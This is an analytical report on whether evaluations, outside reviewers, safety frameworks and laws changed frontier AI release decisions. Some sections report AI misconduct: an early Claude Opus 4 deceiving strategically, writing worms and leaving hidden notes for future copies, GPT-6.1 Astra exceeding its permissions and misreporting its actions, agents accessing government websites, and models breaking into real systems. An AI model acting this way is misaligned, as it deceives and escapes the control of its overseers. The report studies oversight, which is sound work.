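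### When nobody can rule a danger out

Some results rule out a danger. If a model fails the easy steps of an attack, even with good tools and many attempts, it probably can't complete the full attack. Others show that the danger is present, as when a model builds a working attack on a well-defended system. Many results fall between the two, and a company may then apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, saying only that the model might have dangerous biological abilities.

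On a hypothetical biology test scored from 0 to 100, experts might agree that a model scoring below 20 can't give serious help and that one scoring above 80 can, but disagree about the scores in between. A company that adds safeguards unless it can rule out the danger will add them whether the model scores 25 or 95. If the previous model scored 40, executives can order the safeguards before anyone tests the new one. The new model's score then doesn't affect the decision to add safeguards, though it may still affect how strong they are.

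The precaution may be justified, because a low score may only reflect poor elicitation, and waiting for proof of danger could mean waiting too long. But the precaution also makes it hard to say later what the test achieved. The record will show a worrying score followed by new safeguards, although the same safeguards would have followed almost any score.

In October 2024, Anthropic had already stopped requiring prespecified evaluations and begun requiring an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. It made the change because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The reason is sensible, but the change leaves outsiders with no fixed pass mark against which to check the company's conclusion.

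In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its threshold for AI research. In the update log on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6 because it had already promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That condition was enough to require a report, and new frontier models are generally meant to meet it.

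### A threshold met by forecast

The current version of the AI research threshold depends even less on testing a single model. A model would meet it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic finds that AI progress has doubled in speed, that automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and that the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a combined factor of 9, a doubled year brings a factor of 81.

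Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases in which AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress steady.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, which had access to private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

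According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated in a broader assessment that the pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The true pace could therefore be more or less than double the earlier rate.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing with the US financial regulator that it had met the threshold. In the filing, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because a forecast about the pace of research can meet the threshold even if no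 model on sale does. But this makes it very hard to identify a test result that led Anthropic to its conclusion.

The immediate consequences were also unclear, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, Mathur reports him saying that the company was acting proactively to meet a higher standard of safety and security, not responding to an incident. Whether the threshold finding contributed to the delay is an open question.

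### Results without a stated pass mark

In 2025, when companies still mostly argued that their models lacked dangerous abilities, there was already a gap between their scores and their conclusions. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared the published results with the companies' conclusions and found that companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated safety or what result would have changed their minds.

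OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but the company placed it just short of the High threshold without explaining why. OpenAI also argued that its models' hacking abilities weren't dangerous because they didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges, yet one of its systems solved 70% of them and the company never said what score would have counted as dangerous. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough on hacking tests to make its conclusion believable, but it didn't give a cutoff either. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

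Even a stated pass mark would not have helped much if the company could change the score by changing how it ran or scored the test. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of another research benchmark, although METR had earlier scored the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic had been less successful than METR at eliciting the model's abilities.

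In a comment under the review, he added that he didn't expect evaluation results to affect companies' safeguards or their training and deployment decisions much in practice, partly because he found the safety frameworks weak or vague. His review covered what companies published, and he didn't trace any particular decision. Its stronger lesson is that outsiders can't tell whether a result came close to changing a company's mind unless the company says what result would have done so.

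### When the case rests on safeguards

By late 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They now argued the models were safe to release because classifiers would block harmful answers and security would stop criminals from stealing the weights, the files that contain the trained model.

This changed which tests could affect a release. Once a company has accepted that a model may be dangerous, another high score in biology has little effect on the decision unless it suggests the model has reached a higher threshold. Jailbreak tests matter more. When a jailbreak succeeds, staff can see which protection failed, repair it and test again before launch. Such a repair is also easier to trace to a test result than a general decision to be careful.

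Companies can be vague about safeguards too. xAI said it had deployed filters against requests related to biological and chemical weapons, but did not describe the filters or say how robust they were. Outsiders can test a public model's filters by attacking it, but they have no comparable way to check whether someone could steal the weights.

A company can also change the standard that its safeguards have to meet. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the revised standard. Anthropic said it made the change because the biological threat came from many people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft. That may be true, but the timing could also be explained by the company being unable to meet the older standard.

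### Who has the last word

In December 2025, shortly before Anthropic's rewrite, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Their ideal is close to the simple rule at the start of this section. A company sets a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that its safeguards must meet once that sign appears, and it pauses if it can't meet the standard.

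No company came near the ideal. Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34%, and Cohere, which sells models to businesses, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

The findings on decision roles are the most relevant to whether a warning can stop a launch. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" when discussing major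 steps like pausing development.

These scores rate documents, so they don't show whether a company follows its framework or makes careful decisions despite a thin one. The benchmark is also severe for such a young industry, though not impossibly so, since a company that copied the best practices already present in the group would have scored 54%. On governance alone it would have scored 75%, against a median of 20%, and companies can improve there without waiting for better science, for example by writing down who can stop a release.

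### What the law adds

The European Union comes closest to making a bad result block a release. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. Signatories also promise to release a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. A bad enough result should therefore stop a release, but the developer judges the risks first. The European Commission can later require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

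California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law sets no level of danger at which release becomes illegal, so a bad result can block a launch only indirectly, if the company's own framework requires it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

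This gives companies a reason to be careful about which promises they put in the legal document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, is separate from its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for these rules. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment and calls it weaker than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. If courts look only at the legal document, a company could break a more demanding voluntary promise without being fined.

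New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to releases in 2026. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that became law instead relies on published frameworks and incident reports, much as California's law does.

Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei called for legislation that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies and let regulators block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable. Calvin objected to a leaked Anthropic draft bill because he thought it would override significant parts of state law while setting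 an "enormously high bar" for the federal executive to block a model.

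## Outside evaluators: access, time and authority

In most places, nobody has to act on what an outside evaluator finds. Even accurate findings can affect a release only if the evaluator has a version of the model close to the one customers will get, enough time to test it, and permission to tell someone who can change the plan. That person must then respond, either because a rule requires it or because the warning is persuasive.

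### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. The developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Their funding came mostly from a small set of philanthropies, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would explain.

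These figures depend on what evaluators and funders disclose, so they miss any test that a developer left out of its system card. They also count evaluations without weighting them, so a quick automated quiz can count as much as weeks of expert attacks. Most importantly, they show who ran the tests, not whose results the executives used, so outsiders could run a third of the tests and have much more or much less than a third of the influence.

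### Access to the model

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that evaluators may receive. With "black-box" access, they can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access gives evaluators full access to the system and lets them fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes.

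Deeper access can make tests more accurate by raising the share of flaws they catch and reducing false alarms. If a model refuses to help with an attack, an evaluator with ordinary access may not be able to tell whether the model lacks the ability. Testing a version without refusals or filters shows more clearly what it can do. Evaluators also need information, such as the developer's own results and details of its safeguards, to interpret what they see.

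Access also creates risks and extra work for developers. Charnock and colleagues discuss leaks of trade secrets, misuse of models without safeguards and the staff time needed to supervise outsiders, though they think protections used in other industries can probably manage these problems. METR disclosed a security breach in its *Updates* in August 2026. Attackers had stolen one of its access keys, but the key was for public models and METR believed that no sensitive information had been exposed.

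Even outside evaluators with generous access may not test the version that is released. Developers keep training a model until shortly before launch, so outsiders often test a checkpoint, a version saved during training. Later training may remove a flaw they found or add abilities the checkpoint lacked, so their results may make the released model look more or less dangerous than it is. Outside evaluators of frontier models have faced this problem from the start. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement about GPT-4 from the team that later became METR, which said it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before it could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

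### How many days outsiders get

The EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Disclosed testing periods have usually been shorter. The table draws on a list in the blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model researched the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so the individual entries are less certain than the general pattern.

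| Model and launch date | Outside evaluator | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access began 7 days before launch |
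| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many developers don't disclose how long outside evaluators had, so these models may not be typical. Evaluators had longer with some older models. For example, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch.

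The evaluation period also has to leave the developer time to act on the results. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. Six days might be long enough to adjust a filter or postpone an announcement, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again.

Lack of time seems to have prevented Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, from reaching a result on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ahead of the launch on 5 February. It expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. Three days is enough for evaluators to learn something from ready-made tests, but too short to design a good test for behaviour they haven't seen before.

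### What the British and American institutes can do

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explained in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers. It therefore depends on developers letting it test unreleased models, and it can't order them to delay a launch. It still has influence. Its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, it works with the national cyber security agency, and system cards for several 2026 models list flaws it found. The institute says it does not aim to certify any system as safe.

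Its American counterpart began under President Biden and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, under President Trump. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department and has a budget of $10 million a year, according to *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. METR says that in six months it raised commitments of about seven times that sum. According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

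In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. This is good access for an outside evaluator. But the announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer notes that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government is legally required to listen to CAISI.

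The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

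By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

A ban on publishing doesn't stop CAISSI from privately warning a developer or a government official. A private warning might even work better, because the developer has less reason to be defensive. But if the developer ignores the warning, customers, legislators and journalists won't know about it. Researchers also can't compare the centre's findings with what the developer did, which makes the centre's contribution very hard to measure.

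Other federal arrangements are no stricter. In August 2026, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The administration has since declined to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

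### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company, with access like that of employees, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could avoid several of the problems above because they could follow a model through training and test it well before launch.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede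 a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports these terms and says Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic because banks, unlike Anthropic, can't choose who supervises them.

Only METR has this much access. Evaluators on a middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Organisations on the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

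OpenAI's clearest public step, a smaller one, was to let one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spend three weeks attacking the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing after Amodei's essay of 30 November, judged that the companies were doing good by letting evaluators in but were not providing the full access they had promised, largely to protect their intellectual property.

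METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how much the terms of outside review can differ. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For its 5 November review, on automated research, METR had extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the redacted information.

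These reviews can be blunt. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about Anthropic's February report, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, so the criticism probably changed what the company published about its risks.

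METR's review of the February report could hardly have changed the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. The model went on sale on 5 February, and METR published its review on 8 May. The November review concerned models that Anthropic had on 15 July, almost four months earlier. Reviews this late can affect only later models, unless the company is willing to withdraw a model it already sells.

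Preparing for an outside evaluator can also uncover problems. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts. That set contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes. METR's request led to this discovery before METR had produced any results, so a study of METR's findings alone would miss the contribution.

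### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Outside evaluators rarely say whether a company should release a model. Apollo Research did so in 2025, after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4 for scheming, which means covertly working against the model's developers or users. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for the model reports the findings.

Apollo put the model in artificial situations where deception would help it achieve a goal. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any frontier model it had previously studied. In some runs, the model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo acknowledged that these attempts would probably not have worked in practice, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy that version internally or publicly.

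Anthropic released a different version of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Its own staff had also seen early versions behave deceptively, especially when a system prompt (the standing instructions that a business customer gives a model) encouraged misconduct or the single-minded pursuit of a goal. They thought this happened mainly because these versions obeyed harmful system prompts too readily. Some would help plan terrorist attacks if told to. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out training examples meant to teach the model to resist such prompts. It restored the examples, made other changes in training and judged that the problem was largely solved.

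The system card attributes the repair to Anthropic's own diagnosis and presents Apollo's finding as confirmation. Apollo had noticed the symptoms, but staff who saw a model agreeing to help terrorists would have had reason to repair it anyway. The card does not establish whether Apollo's warning came before the decision to retrain, so the warning may have made the work more urgent or persuaded someone senior that it mattered. The evidence doesn't support the claim that Apollo stopped a dangerous model from being released.

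Anthropic relied on its own tests to conclude that the changes had also dealt with Apollo's concerns, and the card reports no second round of Apollo's tests on the released version. This is a serious gap because Apollo's advice not to deploy came from those tests, and repeating them would have been the most direct way to check whether it still applied.

### The dispute over whether outside evaluation helps

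Apollo has published an account of how evaluations are meant to reduce risk. Apollo assumes that regulations will require independent audits, and action when the results are concerning. Evaluators would then identify dangerous systems, and governments or companies would keep them away from places where they could do damage. Apollo also hopes that striking demonstrations will persuade policymakers to write such rules.

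In early 2026, a critic within the AI safety community argued that this plan had failed because the regulations it needs don't exist. The critic also argued that companies should have to show that a model is safe, but that outside testing lets them proceed unless someone else shows that it is dangerous. Evaluators, in the critic's view, are too close to the companies to correct this, because they depend on the companies for access and often exchange staff with them. The critic knew of no outside evaluation that had led to a model being blocked, postponed or restricted before deployment.

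Defenders replied that relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped bring them about. They also said that legislators find it easier to require testing once competent testers exist. Apollo's hope of influencing policymakers fits this reply, because a demonstration can help win support for a law before any law requires the test.

The law still provides less than Apollo's plan needs. Under Europe's code, outside evaluators should have appropriate access, but the developer makes the first judgement of the risks. American rules require less. Some regulation does exist, contrary to the critic's claim, but the critic was right that an outside evaluator's warning does not by itself oblige anyone to stop a launch.

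The argument about the burden of proof applies to some outside evaluations more than others. If an evaluator looks for dangerous abilities and finds none, the developer can present that result as reassurance. But when METR reviews a Risk Report, the developer has to make its case first, and METR then judges whether the evidence supports it. Outside evaluation can therefore put the burden on the developer if the developer has to publish an argument and the evaluator is free to reject it.

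One defender of evaluators' independence compared them with financial regulators, who also recruit from the industry they oversee because few other people have the expertise. The comparison is a fair answer to complaints about hiring from the industry, but it doesn't address the worry about access, because a government doesn't usually need a bank's goodwill to inspect it. Anthropic's new terms remove its veto over METR's publications, though the company still decides who gets access.

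Leicht raised a different problem in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, at around the time of OpenAI's o1. When worrying results repeatedly appear beside a launch and nothing happens, people get used to ignoring them. If the model then causes no obvious harm, opponents of regulation can say that the evaluators raised a false alarm. He proposed that each evaluation should lead to a recommendation, not necessarily from the evaluators, that could range from releasing the model without limits to not releasing it at all. Recommendations would at least make it clear when a company had gone against one, as Anthropic would have done if it had released the version that Apollo tested.

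The critic's factual claim was already doubtful if "restricted" includes small repairs, because developers had fixed safeguards after outsiders broke them. The record on larger decisions since then is mixed. Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is no longer plausible that testing never restricts a release. But OpenAI based its published explanations for both decisions mainly on its own tests, and Amodei, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, says Anthropic delayed Mythos because it wanted stronger cyber safeguards.

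The US government also intervened in mid-2026, using export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delaying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer reported that CAISI's evaluations seemed to have had little influence and that the block resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders.

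It is less clear whether METR's November review influenced Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model. METR published the review five days before Anthropic declared its research threshold met, so the review may have contributed to the delay that followed. But METR was working from Anthropic's own data, and the company may have reached the same view without the review.

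## Releases that were withheld, delayed or restricted after testing

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back or limited models, citing test results as the reason. To estimate how much those results contributed to a decision, we need to know what the company had planned, what the tests found, what other reasons it had for caution, and who says the results mattered. Companies usually publish the finding and the decision, but rarely the earlier plan.

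### Claude Opus 4: safeguards already on the way

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was Anthropic's first model with ASL-3 protections. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes these as measures against theft of the model's weights and against universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests.

The reason was the risk that the model could help someone acquire a biological weapon. In one trial in the system card, people wrote plans for acquiring such a weapon, and those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that someone might try to make a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".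 Anthropic said it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, but didn't claim that it had.

In February 2025, Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 that there was a substantial probability its next model would need ASL-3 protections, which it was already preparing. Its policy also required these protections unless it could rule out the danger, which would have been very difficult without testing. Anthropic would therefore probably have added the same safeguards to Opus 4 without testing it. Only a clearly reassuring result could have changed the decision, so the Opus 4 results contributed little to it. The earlier results for Sonnet 3.7 may have contributed more, because they gave Anthropic a reason to start preparing the safeguards.

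Testing may have made a larger difference to Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model that Anthropic launched on the same day as Claude Opus 4 but without ASL-3 protections. If Anthropic would otherwise have applied those protections to both models as a precaution, the test results led it to release Sonnet 4 without them.

In September 2023 Anthropic said that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would have defined the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out that the company had released Opus 4 without publishing everything it had promised, including "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had made the 2023 policy outdated, and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. The biology results led to a launch with filters under the policy in force in May 2025, but under the 2023 wording they should have delayed the launch until the missing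 definitions were ready.

### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't monitor those users, cut them off or repair a filter later, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. Because the release can't be reversed, testing beforehand matters more than it does for a model the developer hosts.

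On 11 July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of an open-weight model it had planned to launch the following week. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

OpenAI researchers described the main tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Acting as a well-funded attacker, they trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they gave it tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web during training. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. Even after this training, the model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. It may have been slightly better at biology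 than other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

That claim is more believable than most because we can work out what OpenAI would have had to do after a bad result. If the altered model had reached High, OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk. It's hard to think of any that would still work once strangers could run the model on their own computers, so OpenAI would have had to withhold the model or abandon its own rule.

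However, this only shows that the decision depended on the result. Judging by the July plan, OpenAI would have released the same model about three weeks earlier if it had skipped the additional tests. The tests gave the company better grounds for its decision and probably delayed the release, but they didn't change what it released.

Even the three-week delay may not have been entirely due to safety. Altman had already postponed the model in June for reasons unrelated to risk, and OpenAI may have wanted more time because the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight competitor, on the day of his July announcement. But The Verge had reported days earlier that the launch was imminent, so OpenAI is not the only source for the original date. Outside experts also reviewed the study's methods, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and which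 it had not.

### Claude Mythos Preview: a choice outside the framework

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not make it generally available. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to a limited group of organisations that could use the model to find and repair flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model separately and also found it better at hacking than earlier models.

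Anthropic's framework did not require this restriction, because the version then in force had no threshold for hacking. The executives chose to limit the model because of what they had learned about it. The restriction was stricter than the one Anthropic had placed on Opus 4 under its policy, which still allowed Opus 4 to go on general sale.

Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing out that it had held Mythos back for four months. That period runs from February, when the model first existed, to June, when Anthropic put models of this class on general release. The actual delay was probably shorter, because Anthropic would have needed some of that time for ordinary testing and launch preparations.

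The test result probably changed Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview, although the only direct testimony comes from the company. Anthropic had sold its earlier leading models to the general public, including Claude Opus 4.6 that February, so without the result it would most plausibly have released Mythos Preview generally in the spring. Hacking ability was also the clearest difference between Mythos Preview and those models. There were other possible reasons to limit access. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power may prefer a few big customers to millions of small ones. Restricting a model to selected organisations also attracts attention.

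### GPT-6 Astra: one launch, several restrictions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after a delay, launching it in phases and limiting its hacking functions. These three measures probably had different causes.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is the hardest of these decisions to attribute to a test. OpenAI has not published the launch date it planned before August, so outsiders don't know how long the delay was. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* links the summer's training pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, but OpenAI also had its early evidence about Astra by then.

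The phased launch also had more than one purpose. The first customers were organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work. According to Gulf News, people on the free tier or the cheapest paid plan would get no access even in the wider rollout. The cost of running the model is a more likely reason for that exclusion than the hacking result, since a criminal could easily pay for a better plan.

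The limit on hacking functions is the restriction most closely connected to the tests. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, reports that Astra would refuse advanced tasks such as writing a working attack to prove that a software flaw is real. It also reports that OpenAI planned to let vetted specialists do more of this work through Daybreak, including confirming flaws, analysing malicious software and developing ways to detect attacks.

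Once OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, its framework also required it to judge its safeguards adequate before releasing the model, whereas Anthropic's framework provided no rule in the case of Mythos. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports OpenAI's announcement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". OpenAI was under commercial pressure to launch early and broadly, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 only days before.

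Without the Critical finding, OpenAI would still have imposed some limits, as it had on Astra's predecessor. But it would most likely have let more customers use more of the hacking functions at launch.

It is also unclear which tests led to the restrictions. OpenAI had begun changing its practices because of preliminary evidence, so the later experiments with a hardened browser and operating system supported a classification that the company was already preparing for. Those experiments could have changed the outcome mainly if Astra had failed at the attacks despite good tools and many attempts, in which case OpenAI might have relaxed the restrictions before launch.

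### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and the permissions it had been given, or for how it told users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

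Jain also described a trade-off in making agents persistent. Developers want an agent to keep working when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing file or a refused login, but an agent that is too persistent may look for a way around the refusal. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models, so the training that improved it for customers may also have made it more likely to exceed its permissions. This explanation fits the decision well because it identifies a specific fault and a plausible reason why a newer model would have it.

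OpenAI published no score for the fault and no passing threshold. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure. Because the standard was unpublished, executives had a lot of discretion over such a close result, and they might have accepted it in a calmer month.

Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before it announced the delay, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. The incidents involved the same kind of behaviour as the test result, so their effects on the decision are especially hard to separate. The incidents could have caused the delay directly, or led OpenAI's executives to take the test result more seriously.

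The objection to releasing the update seems to have started with people close to the tests, since Beaumont reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns. Two details count against the sceptical reading that OpenAI gave up a minor update to look responsible before the White House meeting. The Wall Street Journal broke the story before OpenAI commented, whereas a company making a gesture would more likely announce it itself. The news also came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where Altman was the main speaker and a new model would have been useful.

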